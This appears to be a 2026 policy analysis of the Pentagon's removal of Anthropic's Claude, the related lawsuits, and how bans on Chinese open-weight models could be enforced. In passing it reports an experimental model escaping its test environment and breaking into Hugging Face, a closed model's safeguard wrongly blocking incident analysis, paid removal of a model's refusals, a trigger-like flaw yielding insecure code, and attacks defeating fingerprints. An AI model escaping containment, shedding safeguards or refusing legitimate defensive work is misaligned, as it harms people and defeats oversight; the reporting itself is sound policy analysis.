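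A memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set the working rules. News reports date it March 6, and the court record March 5. Units had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, starting with systems for the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Contractors had to certify that they had met the same deadline. The memo was narrower than Hegseth's announcement because it required contractors to stop using Claude on Pentagon work but not on other work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

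What Davies called exemptions worked as waivers. Only Davies could grant them, and only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative." The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risks. These terms are much stricter than those in Section 1532, which lets the defense secretary excuse a mission-critical use of DeepSeek even if another model would do. The memo shows that the Pentagon can write strict waiver terms when Congress hasn't required them.

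Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). He thought contractors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, including any open-source code it had written. It is unclear whether the requests came or whether Davies granted any.

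### From February to October

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access the same day. The Treasury Department had removed the models by the end of the following week. These details come from the record in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The quick removal interrupted work in some places, including the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

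Contractors also moved quickly. Ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. Without that guidance, a contractor could cancel its subscription in a day and still not know whether it had complied.

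The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the six months ran out, according to a March story carried by the radio station WDEZ. Some contractors were considering ways to drop Claude that would let them restore it quickly. Like companies that expect a waiver to be renewed, they had little reason to spend money on a change that might not last. It was reasonable to expect a settlement because the negotiations had not really stopped. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close."

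On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and one of the two designations. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon remained free to choose other suppliers and the second designation stayed in force.

In April, Anthropic began offering government agencies a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had started using it, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it too. NASA's use did not break the ban, which Lin had already suspended. The National Security Agency's use is harder to explain, because the agency is part of the Pentagon and the memo covered all Pentagon systems. Davies might have granted an exemption, or officials might have decided that none was needed.

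The Pentagon moved more slowly than the civilian agencies. On March 17 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps had already ruled out using Claude in Maven by March 20. But in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

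The six months ended on August 27, and the memo's 180 days on September 2. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. So about a tenth of the classified work was still running on Claude a week after the deadline. Under the memo, each of those uses needed an exemption. If Davies granted them, the waiver process worked as written, but if not, the Pentagon let its own deadline pass. Lin had also blocked part of the legal basis for the ban, so officials may not have regarded the date as binding.

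The South Korean news site iNews24 cited an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. iNews24 attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, but the Spanish news site Qué! noted in *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) that nobody had explained the missed deadline. By October 14, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had also said that the military no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026). Palantir sells Maven to the military, so Sankar had an interest in describing the change as smooth.

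### What was quick and what was slow

Replacing the model itself took almost no time. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Claude was easier to replace because it sat on top of existing software. It read and summarized data from other systems but did not control weapons.

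The software built around Claude was harder to replace. It included AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of tasks. Developers had made them to search large amounts of data, and switching suppliers meant losing them. Because an agent's instructions are adjusted to one model's behavior, another model may follow them differently, and someone has to test the agent again.

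Security approvals also took months. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order, but the Pentagon was still testing those models more than three months later.

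Users' habits may take the longest to change. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn. A figure like Michael's 90% doesn't capture this risk, because it measures how much work has moved, not whether people do it as well as before.

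There is little evidence on how well the replacements perform. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but Michael had also led the negotiations with Anthropic. Another official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

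Michael concluded instead that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whoever made it. With several approved models already on its networks, the Pentagon could skip most of the security reviews the next time it had to remove one, but it would still have to rebuild agents and retrain people.

### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), each case challenged a separate designation. The courts reached opposite results.

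| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A law on suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Claim of retaliation for Anthropic's views | Accepted | Rejected |
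| Other measures | Blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Not part of the case |

Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond first, and had not shown that the company met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. But Lin rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and ruled for five agencies, including NASA, because they had not made a final decision to drop Claude.

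The appeals court's majority held that designating Anthropic was reasonable after the company refused to allow the disputed uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the defense secretary had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly restricted AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

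Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, though they reach different conclusions about why the government acted. Together they let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its purchases, while civilian agencies may buy Claude and defense contractors may use it in their other business. Lin had also made clear that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so it could have finished removing Claude even if it had lost both cases.

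The appeals ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the president in three major cases since 2018.

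### What carries over to foreign models

The time the removal took is probably the lesson that applies best to other cases. The Pentagon had a firm order, willing American suppliers and a strong political reason to hurry, and it still needed about seven months. A large company that had built its customer service or coding tools on Alibaba's Qwen would face the same rebuilding and retraining, though fewer security reviews. An order to drop such a model in 30 days, the time Congress allowed for DeepSeek, would probably lead to many requests for waivers. The Pentagon could more easily remove DeepSeek in 30 days because Claude was the only model on its classified systems when Section 1532 took effect.

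The case also helps separate the worry that a foreign developer could tamper with a model already in use from the worry that it could corrupt a later version. Michael warned in his original memo on the designation that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that it could not reach a copy running on the Pentagon's systems and that such a copy does not change by itself. The government did not dispute this, and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt future versions before delivering them. The developer of a Chinese model running on an American server can't alter that copy either, so an agency that keeps it for a few months while looking for a replacement runs no new risk if it refuses updates. An agency that uses a Chinese company's hosted service has less time, because its data keeps going to that company.

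Anthropic's legal arguments would help a foreign developer less. Lin suggested that Congress left the usual hearings out of the supply-chain law because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no right to them. Section 1532 is an act of Congress, and judges upheld a similar act against Kaspersky. Disputes with Chinese developers are also less likely to be settled quickly, so officials would have less reason to delay in the hope of a settlement.

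The biggest difference is that copies of Qwen would be harder to find. The Pentagon knew where most of its copies of Claude were because Anthropic and its partners had supplied them under contract, and Anthropic had offered to help with the removal. American companies can download Qwen without signing a contract, and Alibaba has no list of those that run it on their own servers.

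## Can a ban on an AI model be enforced when the model can be copied and renamed?

The government can enforce a ban on an AI model against an organization that runs the model under its original name and keeps honest records. Once a company has retrained and renamed the model, outsiders can rarely prove where it came from unless the company helps them or makes a mistake. The current bans also may not cover the retrained model, because Congress did not say when an altered Chinese model stops counting as Chinese.

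Banned equipment is easier to find than a banned model because each router or camera has a maker, a model number and usually a purchase record. Sellers can disguise equipment, as Aventura did with its cameras, but an inspector who opens the case can still find the original parts. A model's weights are only a file, so a company that downloads them brings nothing through customs and needs no spare parts from the developer. If the company then builds the model into a product, the buyer may not know it is there, as the Pentagon didn't notice the Chinese alloy in the F-35 for 19 years.

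### How Kimi became Composer 2

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 under a license that allows commercial use. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere compared candidate models on measures such as coding knowledge and chose Kimi, which has about a trillion weights, as the starting point for Composer 2. Anysphere first trained it on more text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

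That second stage updated all of the model's weights. An inspector can recognize an unmodified copy of a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file, but changing even one number in the file produces a completely different hash. Compression also changes the hash, because it usually rounds the weights to make the model run faster.

Anysphere launched the resulting model as Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi. Cursor's customers use it as a hosted service, so they had no model file to inspect. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a separate server and found an internal label containing "kimi-k2p5", VentureBeat reported. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. Moonshot's head of pretraining then found that Composer 2 split text into exactly the same pieces as Kimi,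 according to Skila AI.

The public learned of Anysphere's connection to Kimi from a label the company had neglected to hide. Anysphere confirmed the connection the same day, and a co-founder called the failure to disclose it a mistake. The arrangement was legitimate, since Anysphere had access to Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company with a commercial agreement.

Airbnb was more open about Qwen, which it had publicly praised as "fast and cheap". One customized version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A guest using the assistant still could not tell which model wrote the reply.

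### What the House committees found

These details come largely from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published on November 20, 2026. The committees concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Their chairmen compared the models to Huawei equipment and DJI drones, which spread because they were cheap and effective, but said tracing a model's derivatives would be far harder than locating equipment.

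The evidence suggests that use is widespread, but it is imprecise. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That figure doesn't measure American use. One download can serve millions of people, and an automated system may download the same model repeatedly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the Chinese share of global AI workloads reportedly rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. The 30% figure probably comes from traffic on OpenRouter, in which case it has the same bias as that marketplace's rankings.

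By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China. Many of these are probably experiments that nobody uses, but the total also excludes any derivatives that companies kept private. A ban that named only Qwen would leave officials to decide which derivatives it covered.

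The committees have stronger evidence that use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so spending records would not show that they used Chinese models. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed models from 25 Chinese families. That count excludes families that had cost less than $5,000 in computing and operation.

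Even so, DoorDash could produce a count, which suggests that companies can track their own use if they keep records. Outsiders have much more trouble. Two congressional committees needed seven months, with documents and briefings from the companies, to describe the use at three of them. Two of the three, Airbnb and Anysphere, were already known to use Chinese models before the inquiry, so these cases are of little help in estimating how many other companies hide their use. Some executives are open about it, such as Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, who has publicly promoted using Chinese models to cut costs, according to a July 2026 Slashdot story.

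In both the Airbnb and the Cursor cases, an American company also supplied the servers or the access to the model. These hosts are the closest equivalent to the carriers that reported their Huawei equipment to the FCC. A company that runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, as Thomson Reuters does with Qwen, has no host that could report it. Some large users could become easier to track, because newer Chinese licenses require them to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. Investigators could ask for that agreement, but older models would remain available on the old terms.

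### What "developed by" covers

Even if the Pentagon knew the full history of every model its contractors used, it would still have to decide which ones Section 1532 bans. The table applies the section's phrase "developed by" to different things an American contractor might do with DeepSeek's weights.

| What the contractor does | Does the ban cover the result? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs them unchanged on American servers | Yes | DeepSeek developed the model, and the text has no exception for where it runs |
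| Compresses or renames the model | Almost certainly | The contractor has changed the format or label, not developed a new model |
| Retrains it lightly on company documents | Probably | Most of what the model can do still comes from DeepSeek |
| Retrains it heavily, as Anysphere did with Kimi | Unclear | Both companies developed part of it |
| Trains a separate model on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not | The new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights |

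Companies retrain models often enough for the unclear cases to matter. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions DeepSeek avoided for political reasons. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776, and could cite DeepSeek's own releases as support. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several models that it had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and most people would call those DeepSeek's models. By the same reasoning, Perplexity should count as the developer of R1 1776. The Pentagon could answer that a model can have two developers and that the ban applies if either is DeepSeek. That reading is better for security, but Congress didn't spell it out.

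The word "successor" stops DeepSeek from escaping the ban by releasing a new version under another name, but it does not obviously apply to what other companies make from DeepSeek's weights.

Other rules handle partial origin more clearly than the ban Congress wrote to keep DeepSeek out of the Pentagon. The Kaspersky law's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover a retrained model if Congress used it for AI. Moonshot's license for Kimi also covers derivative works. According to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, it requires products above a certain size to display the name "Kimi K2.5" even if they use a modified version.

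Congress could instead set a threshold, such as a share of the training computation. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act treat a company as the provider of a new model if modifying the old one took more than a third of the computation used to train it. By Robinson's estimate, Anysphere used about three times the computation that went into the Kimi base, or about nine times the EU threshold.

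The EU rule makes sense for deciding who must document a model, but it would work badly in a security ban. A company could escape the ban by training the model further, and the extra training may not remove a hidden flaw. The committees cited researchers who found such a flaw in some Chinese models, which write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics.

A ban is also hard to apply to models trained on another model's answers. The White House has described Chinese models as "derived from acts of malicious exploitation" because they were allegedly distilled from American ones. If training on answers makes one model a derivative of another, then an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers is partly Chinese, and Kimi, a Chinese model, may be partly American. Text from Chinese models is also widespread online, so a ban on anything trained on it could cover nearly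 every new model.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of derivation is less dangerous. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but the effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. A separately built model should therefore be less likely to pick up DeepSeek's hidden traits this way, though it could still learn whatever the answers openly contain, including censorship and bad code.

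A narrow reading of "developed by" works as an exemption Congress never wrote, much as Micron's reading of the export rules let it keep shipping to Huawei. The contractor files no justification, and the Pentagon never considers the risk.

Prosecutors would have trouble challenging the contractor because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that liability for a false claim depends on what a company actually knew and believed. A contractor would have a good defense if it sincerely considered its retrained model to be new, but not if its engineers had warned in writing that the model was still DeepSeek.

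### Testing where a model came from

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether one model descends from another. It requires only the ability to send prompts to the suspect model. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more often than the unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models identified as derivatives were derivatives, and the test found 80% to 90% of all the actual derivatives.

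Those results are strong enough to justify opening an inquiry, but not to settle it. If officials tested 1,000 products, 50 of which contained a banned model, and the test caught 85% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would flag about 42 products that contained the model and 19 that didn't, so nearly a third of the flags would be wrong. The largest models in the study also had only about 4 billion weights, and Kimi has about 260 times as many.

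Investigators can detect a renamed copy more reliably if they have its weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare the weights of two models and calculate how likely the similarity would be if each had been trained from its own random starting weights. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The method still worked after a lot of further training. But Cursor's customers don't have Composer 2's weights, so the government would have to demand them from Anysphere.

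*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether one model was derived from another. A model tends to remember text it saw late in training better than text it saw early, and a derivative inherits some of that pattern. The test checks whether the suspected copy's memory matches the order of the original's training data. In tests on more than 40 retrained models, the odds of seeing such a match by chance were about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The tester has to know the training order, however, and for Kimi that information would have to come from Moonshot, which has little reason to help an American agency ban its model.

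If Robinson's estimate is right, Anysphere's training of Composer 2 used more computation than Moonshot's, which would make the model a hard case for all of these tests. It may be an easier case than the estimate suggests, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating practice attempts rather than changing the weights.

Developers can also mark a model in advance. A fingerprint is a secret prompt that produces a particular answer, so that the developer can recognize its model later. Fingerprints often survive ordinary retraining, but *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that can reveal whether another model was trained on that text. *Watermarking Makes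 Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows that such training can be detected even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Both methods depend on the developer. Moonshot might mark its models to enforce its license, but it would probably not share the secret with the Pentagon.

Most of these results come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. A contractor might disguise a model to protect a valuable contract, but it could then no longer defend itself by saying it honestly thought the model was new. A test may therefore be most useful for catching false statements. If officials can check even some declarations, a seller that has to declare its base model takes a real risk by lying. The committees proposed such a declaration, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models behind a product.

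### Limits on a market-wide ban

The speech objection to a ban is weakest when the ban covers only what the government buys or lets contractors use on government work. A ban that stopped private companies and individuals from publishing or downloading a model would be much harder to defend. American courts have treated computer code as speech for decades. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from communist countries, so it may not matter that a Chinese company has no First Amendment rights of its own.

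The government could reply that weights are more like a machine than a text, because people don't read them to learn what the author thinks. It could cite a 2001 ruling in which another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. It is uncertain how far courts will extend either ruling to model weights.

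The TikTok decision gives the government only limited support for banning Chinese AI models. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law mainly because the app could send its users' data to China, which a Chinese model on an American server does not do. If the government instead argued that the models spread Beijing's views, it would be restricting speech because of its content, which courts rarely allow. A ban based on the insecure code the models write would be easier to defend, but the government would have to explain why it had not banned American models that write equally insecure code.

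Companies that rely on open models object on other grounds. In late July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed a letter urging policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models, which they said support research, competition and control over data. Nearly 200 startups also opposed broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capabilities and potential for misuse. Most signatories sell chips, servers or services that open models make more valuable, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones.

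Semafor reported that Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server rather than who made the model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, replies that the developers remain subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to support intelligence work. Sacks is right about data, but that legal obligation still matters for what a developer might put into a model before releasing it.

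A ban on use would also do little to stop criminals from using open-weight models for cyberattacks, one of the worst dangers the committees described. Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks without human help, and testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce its refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker reportedly broke into several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Criminals can download such models and ignore a ban, so it would restrict only the companies that obey it.

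In the proposals that news reports describe, the committees would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, but would not ban them from the whole market. The federal ban would have a narrow waiver process. In July the chairmen acknowledged that companies had practical reasons to use the models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). A separate bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. That bill would raise few speech problems, because the government may praise or criticize a model without forbidding anyone to use it.

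Pressure from Congress can work without a ban. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). It has not committed to a date, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether a later Composer model was built on a new base or retrained again from the old one.

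## How well would restrictions on foreign AI models hold up?

A ban on foreign AI models would probably hold best on the government's own computers, and worst where a private company can download a model without telling anyone. Nobody has yet measured how much such a ban reduces use. The forecasts here are judgments based on earlier bans on equipment, software and apps, and someone else could reasonably draw different numbers from the same record.

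### A formula for effective coverage

A ban can miss its target in three ways. Its text may leave out some of the use that lawmakers were worried about, officials may waive some of what remains, and some of the rest may simply continue. Effective coverage, E, is therefore a product of three shares:

E = s × (1 − w) × d

Here s is the share of the targeted use that the ban covers, w is the share of covered use that officials waive, and d is the share of the remaining covered use that officials find and stop. Users who quit on their own because of the ban count as stopped.

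Invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose a ban covers 90% of the use it was aimed at, officials waive 10% of that, and they find and stop 90% of the rest. E is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. If they find and stop only 30%, E drops to 0.24, and refusing every waiver would raise it only to 0.27. With 90% detection, officials could waive 40% of the covered use and E would still be 0.49. Detection can therefore matter more than waivers for models that anyone can copy and rename.

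The three shares also affect one another. Companies reveal which models they run when they apply for a waiver, and they may not apply if they expect a refusal. If refusing every waiver cut detection from 30% to 25%, coverage in the example would fall slightly, to 0.23. The formula also measures use without accounting for danger, so a model that drafts advertisements counts as much as one that writes code for a weapon.

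### How long a waiver lasts

If officials renew a waiver with the same probability, r, each time it expires, it reaches a second term with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. The expected number of terms, including the first, is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). A waiver with a 50% chance of renewal lasts two terms on average, and one with a 90% chance lasts ten.

The Commerce Department renewed its general license for Huawei in five of six decisions. That gives an estimated renewal probability, r, of about 0.83 and an expected life of six terms, but these figures only restate what happened, and one case is very weak evidence. A standard 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.48 to more than 0.99, so the same history is consistent with an average life of two terms or of more than 200.

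Adding the Pentagon's Section 889 waiver, USAID's waiver and the TikTok enforcement pauses gives 12 renewals in 15 decisions, for a renewal rate (r) of 0.8 and an average of five terms. That estimate is probably too high, because waivers that officials keep extending are more likely to attract attention and so be counted here. It also combines terms ranging from 38 days to six years.

r also isn't really constant. Commerce narrowed the Huawei license, warned carriers, and then let it expire, so its last decision differed from its first. Waivers for AI models could end sooner than waivers for network equipment, because a company replacing a model doesn't have to wait for steel towers. But ending a waiver would achieve less, because the company could keep its copy of the model and use it in secret.

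### The performance and price gap

How many companies ask for waivers will depend on how much they would lose by switching. The best downloadable Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and put it about eight months behind. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier.

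The gap depends on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of competition math problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A company that uses the DeepSeek model to sort support tickets may therefore notice no gap, but one that uses it to write complex software would.

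Later models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, performed about as well as an OpenAI model from the previous December. On hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

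Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. A September report by Mozilla put it at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls, China's immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. These estimates use different tests and models, so they don't establish a trend.

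The gap between Chinese and American AI companies may be wider than the gap between their released models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to wait months. But waiver applicants can only compare models already on sale, so the gap between released models will drive demand for waivers.

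In July, Fortune (2026) compared listed prices for a million tokens of output, about 750,000 words. Anthropic's Fable cost $50, Kimi K3 $15, GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about $0.87.

Such comparisons exaggerate what a ban would cost most companies, because many don't need Fable. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. The Chinese model cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek's advantage has probably grown since then, because the output price that Fortune listed was a quarter of the one CAISI had used. The advantage is also recent, since NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on cost as well as performance.

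### Adoption and American substitutes

American companies' use of Chinese models has grown quickly, at least on OpenRouter. Park (2026), citing CNBC figures, reports that these models handled 4.5% of the text American companies processed there in the first half of 2025, and at least 30% every week from February 8, 2026 into the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the share had reached 58% by mid-July.

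Developers can use Chinese models heavily without depending on them, though. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed worldwide in the week ending November 22. Its figures imply that their share fell from about 61% to 53% in a week. One week may mean little, but OpenRouter's customers can evidently change models quickly. Under a ban, a developer who switched to DeepSeek for its price could pay more for another model and wouldn't need a waiver.

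Companies that run models on their own machines have fewer choices. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that matches Chinese ones on both price and performance. CAISI's tests partly support that conclusion. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. But American open models have been popular. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after release as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had at the same point.

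Officials would find it hard to refuse a waiver to a company that needs a foreign model to respond to a cyberattack. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use an American closed model to analyze the intrusion, but its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. An American open-weight model might have worked too, but a company in the middle of a break-in has little time to compare models.

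### Three designs compared

The table gives a range for each input under three possible bans. The lowest coverage estimate uses the least favorable value of every input and the highest uses the most favorable, so results near either end are less likely than results in the middle.

| | Named developers, defense systems | Contractor-wide | Market-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the ban targets | DeepSeek and High Flyer AI in Pentagon systems and contract work | Chinese models anywhere in a federal contractor's business | Chinese models anywhere in the United States |
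| Share in scope (s) | 0.85–0.95 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Share waived (w) | 0.02–0.1 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Share of the rest stopped (d) | 0.6–0.95 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Effective coverage (E) | 0.46–0.88 | 0.13–0.49 | 0.04–0.43 |

### A ban on named developers in defense systems

Section 1532, a ban of this kind, probably stops between 45% and 90% of the use it targets. The Pentagon's own systems are likely near the top of that range and contractors' tools nearer the bottom. The Pentagon decides what runs on its networks, and the federal bans on Kaspersky and Huawei equipment worked well on systems that agencies ran themselves. DeepSeek also never became as embedded in military work as Claude, which took seven months to remove. The main gap is software that a contractor's supplier built from DeepSeek's weights, because the law is unclear about whether the ban covers it.

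Most waiver requests will probably be for testing and research, like CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Military cybersecurity teams could make the same case as Hugging Face. This work requires few copies of a model, so even generous waivers would exempt only a small share of total use.

Coverage would be much lower if the goal were to keep out all Chinese AI. If, hypothetically, DeepSeek's models made up a third of the Chinese AI used on Pentagon contracts, s could not exceed a third and coverage would be about 30% at best. A contractor that gave up DeepSeek could also switch to another Chinese model, such as Kimi or Qwen.

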